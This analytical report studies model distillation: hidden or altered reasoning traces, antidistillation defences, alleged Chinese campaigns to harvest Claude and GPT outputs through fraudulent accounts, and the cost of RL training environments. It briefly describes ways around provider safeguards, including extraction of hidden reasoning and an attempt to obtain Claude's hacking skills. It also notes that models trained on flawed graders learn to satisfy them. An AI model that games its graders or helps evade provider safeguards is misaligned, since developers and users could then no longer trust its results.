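*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) compared students trained on an agent's actions alone, on actions with the full trace, and on actions with a summary. The tasks came from AppWorld, where a model operates simulated everyday apps for a user, and SWE-bench Verified. One teacher was the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, whose traces are visible. The other was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, for which only OpenAI's summaries were available.

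| Teacher and task | Student's weights | Before training | Actions only | Actions and full traces | Actions and summaries | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, AppWorld | 4 billion | 7.3% | 17.9% | 29.2% | 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AppWorld | 32 billion | 11.5% | 25.4% | 27.8% | 29.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench | 4 billion | 2.7% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench | 32 billion | 5.8% | 14.3% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
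| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 4 billion | 7.3% | 35.1% | Hidden | 48.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 32 billion | 11.5% | 44.4% | Hidden | 59.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench | 4 billion | 2.7% | 18.0% | Hidden | 27.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench | 32 billion | 5.8% | 27.8% | Hidden | 35.2% | 88.2% |

With the open teacher, removing the reasoning traces lowered the student's score by 11 points in one case and 7 in another, and made little difference in the other two. Replacing the traces with summaries recovered the whole loss, although the AppWorld summaries averaged only 26 tokens, compared with 124 for the reasoning they condensed. Students trained on summaries scored slightly higher than those trained on full traces, but the difference is probably not meaningful in general, since it was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench.

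One possible reason full traces did not do better is that the students copied the teacher's style. After training on full traces, the smaller student began 85% of its early reasoning on AppWorld with the teacher's usual opening words, and its typical reasoning shrank from 541 tokens to 70. On a fifth of its tasks, it also ran out of room before finishing. Students trained on summaries kept more of their own way of reasoning.

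The AppWorld results suggest that a better teacher can more than make up for hidden traces. The smaller student reached 35.1% from GPT-5.6 Luna's actions alone, which is higher than it reached with full traces from the weaker open teacher. Both teachers attempted the same 90 training tasks three times each, so the amount of data was similar. (The two teachers' SWE-bench results are not comparable in this way, because the closed teacher supplied far more data.)

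Not every study finds that the loss is so easy to recover. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested students on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks after training with the teacher's full reasoning and on 33.6% after training without it. Cutting off each piece of reasoning after 500 characters lowered success to 31.0%, worse than leaving the reasoning out, perhaps because the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought. When the teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was given a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning didn't get longer and the student succeeded on only 24.4% of tasks.

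*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability in mathematics from commercial models' summaries of their reasoning. Other researchers have shown that outsiders can partly reconstruct the hidden reasoning, which further weakens the protection that hiding it provides.

Hiding traces therefore probably slows a follower somewhat, by making each example less useful. None of these experiments measures the delay in months. The student models were also small. Hidden traces might slow a developer with a much larger model less, because the model already reasons well, or more, because the developer wants the subtler skills that summaries leave out.

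### Altering traces so that they teach less

A developer that wants to keep showing its reasoning could instead change the text so that people can still follow it but student models learn less from it. Researchers call this antidistillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that uses a small stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which words would make the text less useful for training, then makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose those words as it writes.

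The method somewhat reduces accuracy for ordinary users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) puts the accuracy loss at about 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The altered text can also look odd. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language partway through answering an English question. Hartman and Choraria (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, say that such flaws help the follower recognise the altered traces and discard them.

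Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's predictions with those of the stand-in student:

$$p_{\text{shown}} \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma} \times p_{\text{student}}^{\,\gamma}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the stand-in gives each 50%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the value in one of the main tests, the probability of the teacher's preferred word falls from 90% to about 68%. The text loses most where the teacher strongly favors one word and the student favors neither, which is where a student would have the most to learn.

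They then tested both defences against a student that gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from. Without a defence, the student reached about 57% on GSM8K. Antidistillation sampling lowered this to 34% for an ordinary student but only to 52% for the more selective one, so most of the protection disappeared. The defence had looked much stronger in earlier tests because researchers assumed that followers would train on every trace equally.

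Other defences rewrite the trace after the teacher has finished it. Ding and colleagues remove expressions such as "Hmm" and "Wait", then move each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. The removed words contain little information for a reader, but they strongly influence training because they are hard for student models to predict. Putting conclusions first does not bother most readers, but a model trained on the result learns to state results before it has worked them out.

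The 7-billion-weight mathematics model scored 28.5% on AIME after training on 114,000 rewritten traces, compared with 32.7% after training on 17,000 original traces, so using more rewritten traces did not make up for the rewriting.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They had a second model rewrite each trace and searched for the rewriting instructions that most harmed student models. The rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and paraphrasing the rewritten traces did not help them recover.

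| Defence | Effect on students | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | GSM8K falls from 57% to 34%, or to 52% for a selective student | Accuracy falls 5 points, answers take 2.9 times as long to generate, and some text is garbled |
| Product-of-Experts | GSM8K falls from 57% to 39%, or to 49% for a selective student | Accuracy falls about 6 points and answers take 1.6 times as long |
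| Ding and colleagues' rewording | AIME falls from 54.2% to 46.9% for a 32-billion-weight student | About 4% more computing; most readers in a small survey found the traces about as informative |
| Ma and colleagues' rewriting | Accuracy falls by up to 61.3% | No loss of accuracy, but another model must rewrite every trace |

Ma and colleagues' result probably depends on having a model stronger than the teacher to rewrite its traces, which a frontier developer protecting its best model does not have. Their teacher had 7 billion weights and the rewriting model had 120 billion. The teacher's accuracy rose because the larger model corrected its mistakes. Allouah and colleagues also found that this kind of rewriting can seriously reduce the quality of the traces for readers.

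Some other defences barely affect student models. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that DOGe, which retrains part of the teacher, preserved the teacher's reasoning but lowered students' performance by only 4.38%.

A follower can also continue with RL after distilling. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this undoes much of the protection the defences provide. Its antidistillation sampling experiments used a student with only half a billion weights, so the result needs repeating with larger models. If it holds, these defences will do little against serious followers, since developers of reasoning models normally use RL.

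### Long tasks with tools

Distillation has so far worked less well on long agent tasks than in mathematics. R1's 32-billion-weight student reached 91% of its teacher's AIME score. Kopiczko and colleagues' student of the same size reached 66% of GPT-5.6 Luna's score on AppWorld and 40% of its score on SWE-bench. Part of the difference is due to Kopiczko and colleagues using much less data. They had 270 recorded attempts for AppWorld and about 3,000 for SWE-bench, compared with R1's 800,000 examples.

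More data helps, at least on familiar tests. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) presents more than 200,000 recordings of models doing software engineering. The best student model trained on them fixed 61.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but only 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro. The paper warns that the students' behaviour remains tied to that of their two open-weight teachers, including any systematic errors.

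Long recordings are also inefficient training data. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that they often contain repeated commands and pointless exploration, which the student learns to imitate along with the useful steps. Mistakes can also add up. Once the student does something the teacher would not have done, the recordings may not cover its situation, and every later step can take it further from what they cover.

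One response is to let the student make its own attempts, as in RL, and have the teacher judge each token, which gives the detailed guidance of distillation. *SWE-OPD* (2026) tried this with a 9-billion-weight Qwen model as the student and Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, and the student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 35.9% to 39.4%. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for individual tokens, so it suits open-weight teachers better than closed ones.

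The tasks in these experiments are also fairly short. GPT-5.6 Luna needed about 17 turns for a typical task on AppWorld or SWE-bench. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether distillation can pass on the ability to work for days on one project. That ability may separate the next frontier models from their followers.

### Catching up and passing

Every student performed worse than its teacher in the experiments by DeepSeek and by Kopiczko and colleagues. We would expect this, because the training rewards a student for predicting what its teacher would write. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

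A follower can use distillation to get close to the leader and then switch to RL. DeepSeek trained its distilled models without RL to isolate the effect of distillation, and expected that adding RL would improve them substantially. RL should work better when it starts from a distilled model, because more of the model's attempts will succeed and can be reinforced. Epoch AI thinks catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later, but expects followers to need their own RL training and environments to reason well across many kinds of task.

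Distillation also requires access to the teacher. If a leader uses a new model only in-house for six months, followers can't start distilling from it until those six months are over. They can still distil from older or weaker models in the meantime, and QwQ-32B's success as a teacher suggests this may be worth doing. But they would have to develop any skills unique to the private model through their own research.

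## Reports of distillation by companies and governments

American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a very large scale. Their accusations are detailed enough that they are probably true, but it is hard to tell from the public evidence how much those developers gained from it.

### What the companies and agencies allege

The first accusations concerned R1. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

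Anthropic published a much more detailed accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company, which does not offer Claude commercially in China, said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million requests and responses with the model.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an agent, using tools |
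| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, using tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewording politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, although DeepSeek is the best known of the three.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month to the House Select Committee on China. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but objects to using it to create "imitation frontier AI models". Google also reported frequent attempts to copy Gemini but did not name those responsible.

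The White House also reported distillation on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also predicted that models built this way would be unreliable.

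In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign against Claude so far, with nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Three months later, Anthropic's count for Alibaba was five times as high. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five of them. These figures cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average.

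| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi, a phone maker | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime, an image-recognition company that also develops language models. Anthropic says Alibaba used the data to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models.

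On 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

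### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3. In July, within days of its release, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build it. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used others in Thailand. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that he published no evidence, and CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reports that he did not explain how the government reached that conclusion. Moonshot did not respond to either outlet.

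The dates leave little room for Fable to have played a large part. Anthropic made Fable 5 publicly available on 1 July and K3 appeared on 16 July, 15 days later. Some of the lag measurements date Fable 5's release to about 9 June instead, which would make it 37 days. (The United States temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models around that time, which may explain the two dates.)

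K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. Given how long pretraining takes, Moonshot must have settled K3's design, and almost certainly finished most of its pretraining, before it could use Fable. It also would not have had time for a long course of RL with Fable as the grader.

Moonshot could still have done a last round of training on Fable's answers, though. At the average rate in Anthropic's figures, it could have collected 800,000 exchanges in just over three days. DeepSeek used that many examples in the third stage of training R1. Followers can also switch quickly to distilling a newer model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot would still have had to filter the data, train on it and test the result in the remaining days.

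Earlier models had much more time to contribute. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot by February, nearly five months before K3. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the responses for training. The vast majority of those requests went to Claude Opus, an older line of models than Fable.

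The agencies nevertheless maintain that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3. Anthropic's September report does not support this. It covers activity up to August, and only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. The agencies could still be right, since the report presents selected cases and they may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. But Anthropic is best placed to see who was using Fable, and it has not publicly supported the claim in any detail.

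OpenAI's models may also have been distilled. In July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of leading a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 requests across 4,000 accounts, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's counts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

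If the accusation about chips is true, it weakens the case that distillation explains K3's quality. A developer with enough GB300s to pretrain a very large model would have less need to distill Anthropic's models, and some of that quality would come from computing power.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an indirect argument that K3 was distilled from Claude. K3 did well on general tests but poorly at attacking browser software. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained mainly on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of this skill. This explanation is plausible, but a model that is weaker on long, difficult tasks would show the same pattern. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks in the autumn. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public and had seen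 no attempts to distil it, so Moonshot must have found another way to improve, through its own training or by learning from other models.

### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory the day after it appeared. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said they had no legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

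Much of this reply is about whether distillation is wrong rather than whether it happened. If anything, calling it normal practice is evidence that Chinese developers do it. The ministry has a fair point about consistency, though, since American companies trained their own models largely on other people's writing, often without permission. Distilling a Chinese open-weight model also differs from distilling Claude because many open licences, including R1's, allow it.

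Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, had replied earlier to the accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian as saying that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies in September.

DeepSeek has answered more specifically, but only about R1. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes what the company told the referees. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model was trained on text from the web, which would have included any AI-generated text already there.

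Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the statement as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but he thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. DAPO, one such replication, used RL alone to reach the AIME score that DeepSeek had reported for a smaller model.

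The statement covers only reasoning examples from one company, for a model released in January 2025, so it does not contradict Anthropic's claims about DeepSeek's conduct in 2026.

The agencies' case about R1 is also careless with dates. They list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, which came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used some of these for later versions of R1 and V3, but the agencies don't distinguish those from the original versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use. These mistakes are a reason to trust the advisory less on points that outsiders can't check, such as K3's alleged use of Fable.

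### What account logs can show

A company that runs a closed model can see which accounts sent requests, when they sent them, and what the requests and responses contained. Anthropic says it linked accounts to developers through network addresses and other technical data, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax campaign is the best documented because Anthropic watched it before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published plans.

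If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is good evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the account, because Anthropic has not released the logs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank that favours a strong response to China, cautions that the counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has verified them independently. It can also be difficult to tell which company is responsible for a request, as Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

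Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in their accusations because they sell closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. The government's advisory isn't fully independent of the companies either, since Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed hard for the investigation behind it. Still, Anthropic had some reason to keep quiet, because making the accusation meant admitting that banned users had reached its models more than 150 million times in three months.

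Even accurate counts of exchanges would not measure how much a follower's model improved, because many exchanges never became training examples. Z.ai used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its RL environments and other internal software. Grading and programming can help a developer a great deal, but a student model does not learn from them as it does from a teacher's worked answers.

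An exchange can also be almost any size. An agent may make a separate request at each step of a task. At 17 steps per task, which is about typical for GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would cover only 1.4 million tasks. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 150 million tokens, about a twenty-seventh of what Epoch AI thinks is needed to distil R1. But a small number of exchanges aimed at a particular weakness could be more useful than millions of routine ones.

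Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It does not publish the size of the gains, the student models or the tests, so its claim adds little to the evidence from public experiments.

### Whether distillation is decisive

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI development. Anthropic says the followers' rapid advances depend on it "in significant part". Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes the more modest claim that it is part of the reason for their rapid progress. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit of any one campaign.

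Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, does not think distillation is decisive. Much of the evidence fits that view. DeepSeek appears to have reproduced o1's main advance with RL, K3 was largely finished before Fable was public, and in experiments distillation saves far less compute across many subjects than in mathematics.

However, the accused companies presumably found Claude's outputs valuable, since they went to considerable trouble to get them and kept returning after Anthropic banned their accounts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly also saw value in distillation but decided against it. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

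Part of the disagreement is over whether distillation determines if followers can reproduce frontier results or only how quickly they do so. Followers with their own chips, staff and base models would probably reproduce most frontier results without it, but they might take much longer. Under the lag formula, the saving Epoch AI expects from distillation roughly halves the lag. If that is about right, losing access to closed teacher models would roughly double the lag but not stop reproduction.

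Anthropic may have begun a test of how much followers depend on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, in an October update, Anthropic said early results showed its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that month and was only about two months behind the frontier when its weights were released, but Moonshot probably gathered most of its training data before the safeguards took full effect. The open-weight models of 2027 will be more informative. If they fall further behind, losing access to Claude's outputs probably mattered a great deal. If they don't, distillation could still be important, because followers could have distilled other companies' models instead.

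## Evidence on training environments and agent data

Followers that lose access to closed teacher models will have to rely more on their own RL. Training agents with RL takes many simulated workplaces, and leading developers buy many of these under exclusive contracts. That could make frontier agents harder to reproduce than o1 was. So far it seems to have delayed followers by months rather than years, because they can buy simulated workplaces too, or have their own models build them.

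### Why agents need more than an answer key

DeepSeek could add a mathematics problem to R1's training by storing a question and its answer. Training an agent requires working software for it to act in, because the agent takes many actions before there is anything to grade, and each action affects what it sees next. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines an agent task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and a flaw in any of the three can spoil the task.

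One office task in Barber and Denain is making a pivot table of revenue by region. For this, the developer needs a spreadsheet program that behaves like Excel, realistic raw figures and a reference solution for the grader. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of such tasks. Professional work takes more effort to simulate. According to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), the data company Mercor built one set of tests by hiring 256 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent five to ten days constructing imaginary firms with internal files and software.

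The tasks also have to suit the model's current ability. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a 2% success rate, the chance that 16 attempts all fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from, is

$$0.98^{16} \approx 72\%.$$

With 128 attempts the chance falls to about 8%, but the developer then has to run 128 copies of the environment, each for many steps. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Moonshot can run more than 10,000 at once. Tasks can also become too easy, and a developer might drop one once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore constantly need new tasks as the model improves.

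### From a bug fix to a reward

Coding environments are the most sought after, and a public collection called SWE-rebench shows how to make them. Kourabi and Patel expect that leading developers use a similar process:

1. **Collect.** The pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 software projects whose licences permit reuse.
2. **Filter.** It keeps changes that fixed a clearly described problem, that the project accepted, and that added or altered tests.
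3. **Rebuild.** A language model reads each project's documentation and writes instructions for installing the software and running its tests.
4. **Check.** The pipeline runs the tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing else.

Only 21,336 tasks survive, less than 5% of the original number.

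Suppose a task is to fix a calendar program that gives the wrong weekday in leap years. The model receives the bug report and the faulty code. It searches the files, edits a function, runs the program and eventually stops. The grader then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the leap-year test now passes and the others still do, and 0 otherwise. From there, training works as it did for R1 on mathematics problems.

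The tests can be wrong, though. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of bug fixing. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had substantial flaws. A model trained on flawed tasks may learn to satisfy a bad grader, or get no credit for good work.

Developers can get more tasks out of the same code by planting bugs. A project called SWE-smith has a language model insert subtle errors, reverse old fixes or combine several small bugs into a harder one. It keeps each bug that breaks at least one test. Private code is especially useful because other developers can't train on it. Kourabi and Patel believe AI companies are buying failed start-ups partly for their code.

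### What leading developers buy

RL can account for a great deal of progress. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training drove 18 months of improvement. Labs trying to reproduce those gains can't see the tasks behind them, but interviews give a fair idea of what such tasks cost.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
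| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several of their interviewees |
| Contract with one seller | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Several of their interviewees |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize, a seller of environments |

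*The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes, gives a much higher figure of over $1 million per environment at Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures may be compatible, since a $300,000 replica plus 500 tasks at $1,500 each would cost $1.05 million.

Total spending is less certain. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. No public record shows how much it actually spent. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 was about $19 billion, so environments are probably still a small part of what a leading developer spends.

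More than 35 young companies sell environments, and most have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Larger data companies, which began by hiring people to label data or grade answers, now compete with them. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, and much of the work does not involve environments. In July it bought Deeptune, which makes environments, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

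Kourabi and Patel say most of the specialised companies keep their environments private and sell them under exclusive contracts. Anthropic is often a new company's first customer. It also seems to want many competing suppliers, because competition lowers prices. This makes environments cheaper for followers too.

An exclusive contract gives limited protection. It stops the seller from supplying the same Slack replica to a rival, but the rival can look at Slack and build its own. Tasks and graders are harder to copy. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy and that the real bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. Even a well-funded newcomer would need time to learn this.

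### Followers as customers

Chinese developers can buy from some of the same American companies. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest, sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They give no documents or measurements to support this.

Later reporting makes such sales more plausible. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which saw data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. It also relays a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs said they had heard this estimate from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers all kinds of data work.

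Z Finance (2026), in *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*, gives a lower estimate of at most 2 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) for China's whole budget for core advanced data. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data, but if either is about right, China's largest developers together spend less on data than Anthropic had discussed spending on environments.

China's own suppliers are growing quickly, though Huang and Wang put them six months to a year behind their American counterparts. In September, the Chinese supplier UniPat was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $2.5 billion when it was less than a year old. Quality is a serious problem. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. In such cases, a supplier may do the first 5% carefully and pad out the rest. Developers have responded by training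 models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help.

Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in April 2026. In *Open models recap*, Lambert says he found it "kind of shocking" how little outside data the developers seemed to use, though Brand wasn't sure how candid their hosts had been. By July, both were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of developers wanting to buy. Brand expects such purchases to help open-weight models catch up. He thinks followers might get a discount because they would buy the same environments later than the leaders.

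By Barber and Denain's figures, that discount could be 75% to 80% of the exclusive price for a follower that doesn't need exclusive use. The follower can also use tasks that leaders no longer want. A task that the best closed model nearly always solves is of little further use to its developer, but it may be the right difficulty for a follower's model.

### Environments that models build

Followers can also have their own models make environments, which is the approach Chinese developers have described in most detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek took millions of bug reports and fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent based on V3.2 then set up the software for each one. This produced tens of thousands of working environments in at least eight programming languages. Kourabi and Patel say DeepSeek used 24,667 of the resulting tasks in training.

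At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Renting the computing for DeepSeek's entire training run would cost only about $6 million, on the assumptions used earlier for R1, so buying the tasks could have cost more than all the computing. DeepSeek also can't have spent anything like Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing per task, which would have totaled $59 million. Leading developers may therefore get more out of each task by training on it for longer.

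For other kinds of work, DeepSeek had an agent create 1,827 environments. The agent built a simulated setting and its tools, wrote tasks for it and generated solutions. DeepSeek did not release these environments or the software that made them.

By September 2026 the process had become more elaborate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes one agent that installs the software, writes the tests and removes anything that might give away the answer. Several other agents attempt the task. A final agent reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to cheat. This automates much of the checking that human suppliers find hardest to scale, although the agents may miss errors that a specialist would notice.

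Some researchers have published what DeepSeek kept private.

| Collection or project | What it contains | Openly available? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 bug-fixing tasks from real projects | Yes |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 invented environments and tens of thousands from GitHub | No |
| *Agent World Model* (2026) | 1,000 invented environments for shopping, travel, finance and similar tasks | The software that generates them is |
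| *QUEST* (2026) | Invented research tasks and a full training recipe | Yes |
| Environments Hub | Environments from many contributors | Yes |

Prime Intellect, where Brand works, runs the Environments Hub, a site for sharing environments. The company pays for contributions based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research tasks. These environments are useful to small developers, but a frontier developer would already have most of them.

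Academic projects tend to be small. A table in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many that train Qwen models with 3 or 7 billion weights on public question sets. QUEST shows that such work can be competitive in a narrow area. Its largest model, which has 35 billion weights and was trained only on invented tasks, searches the web to write reports with citations. It nearly matched closed agents on eight benchmarks and beat them on some. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach at Alibaba, in which each trained model helps generate better data for the next.

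There are few measurements of how much training environments help. Mercor, which has an interest in the answer, says its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model. It says the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, which any serious follower could afford. Open-weight models' scores on SWE-bench Verified also suggest that environments help. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1, which scored 49.2% in January 2025, and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% in CAISI's test 17 months later. Better base models and distilled agent transcripts must account for part of that rise.

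### Data from real use

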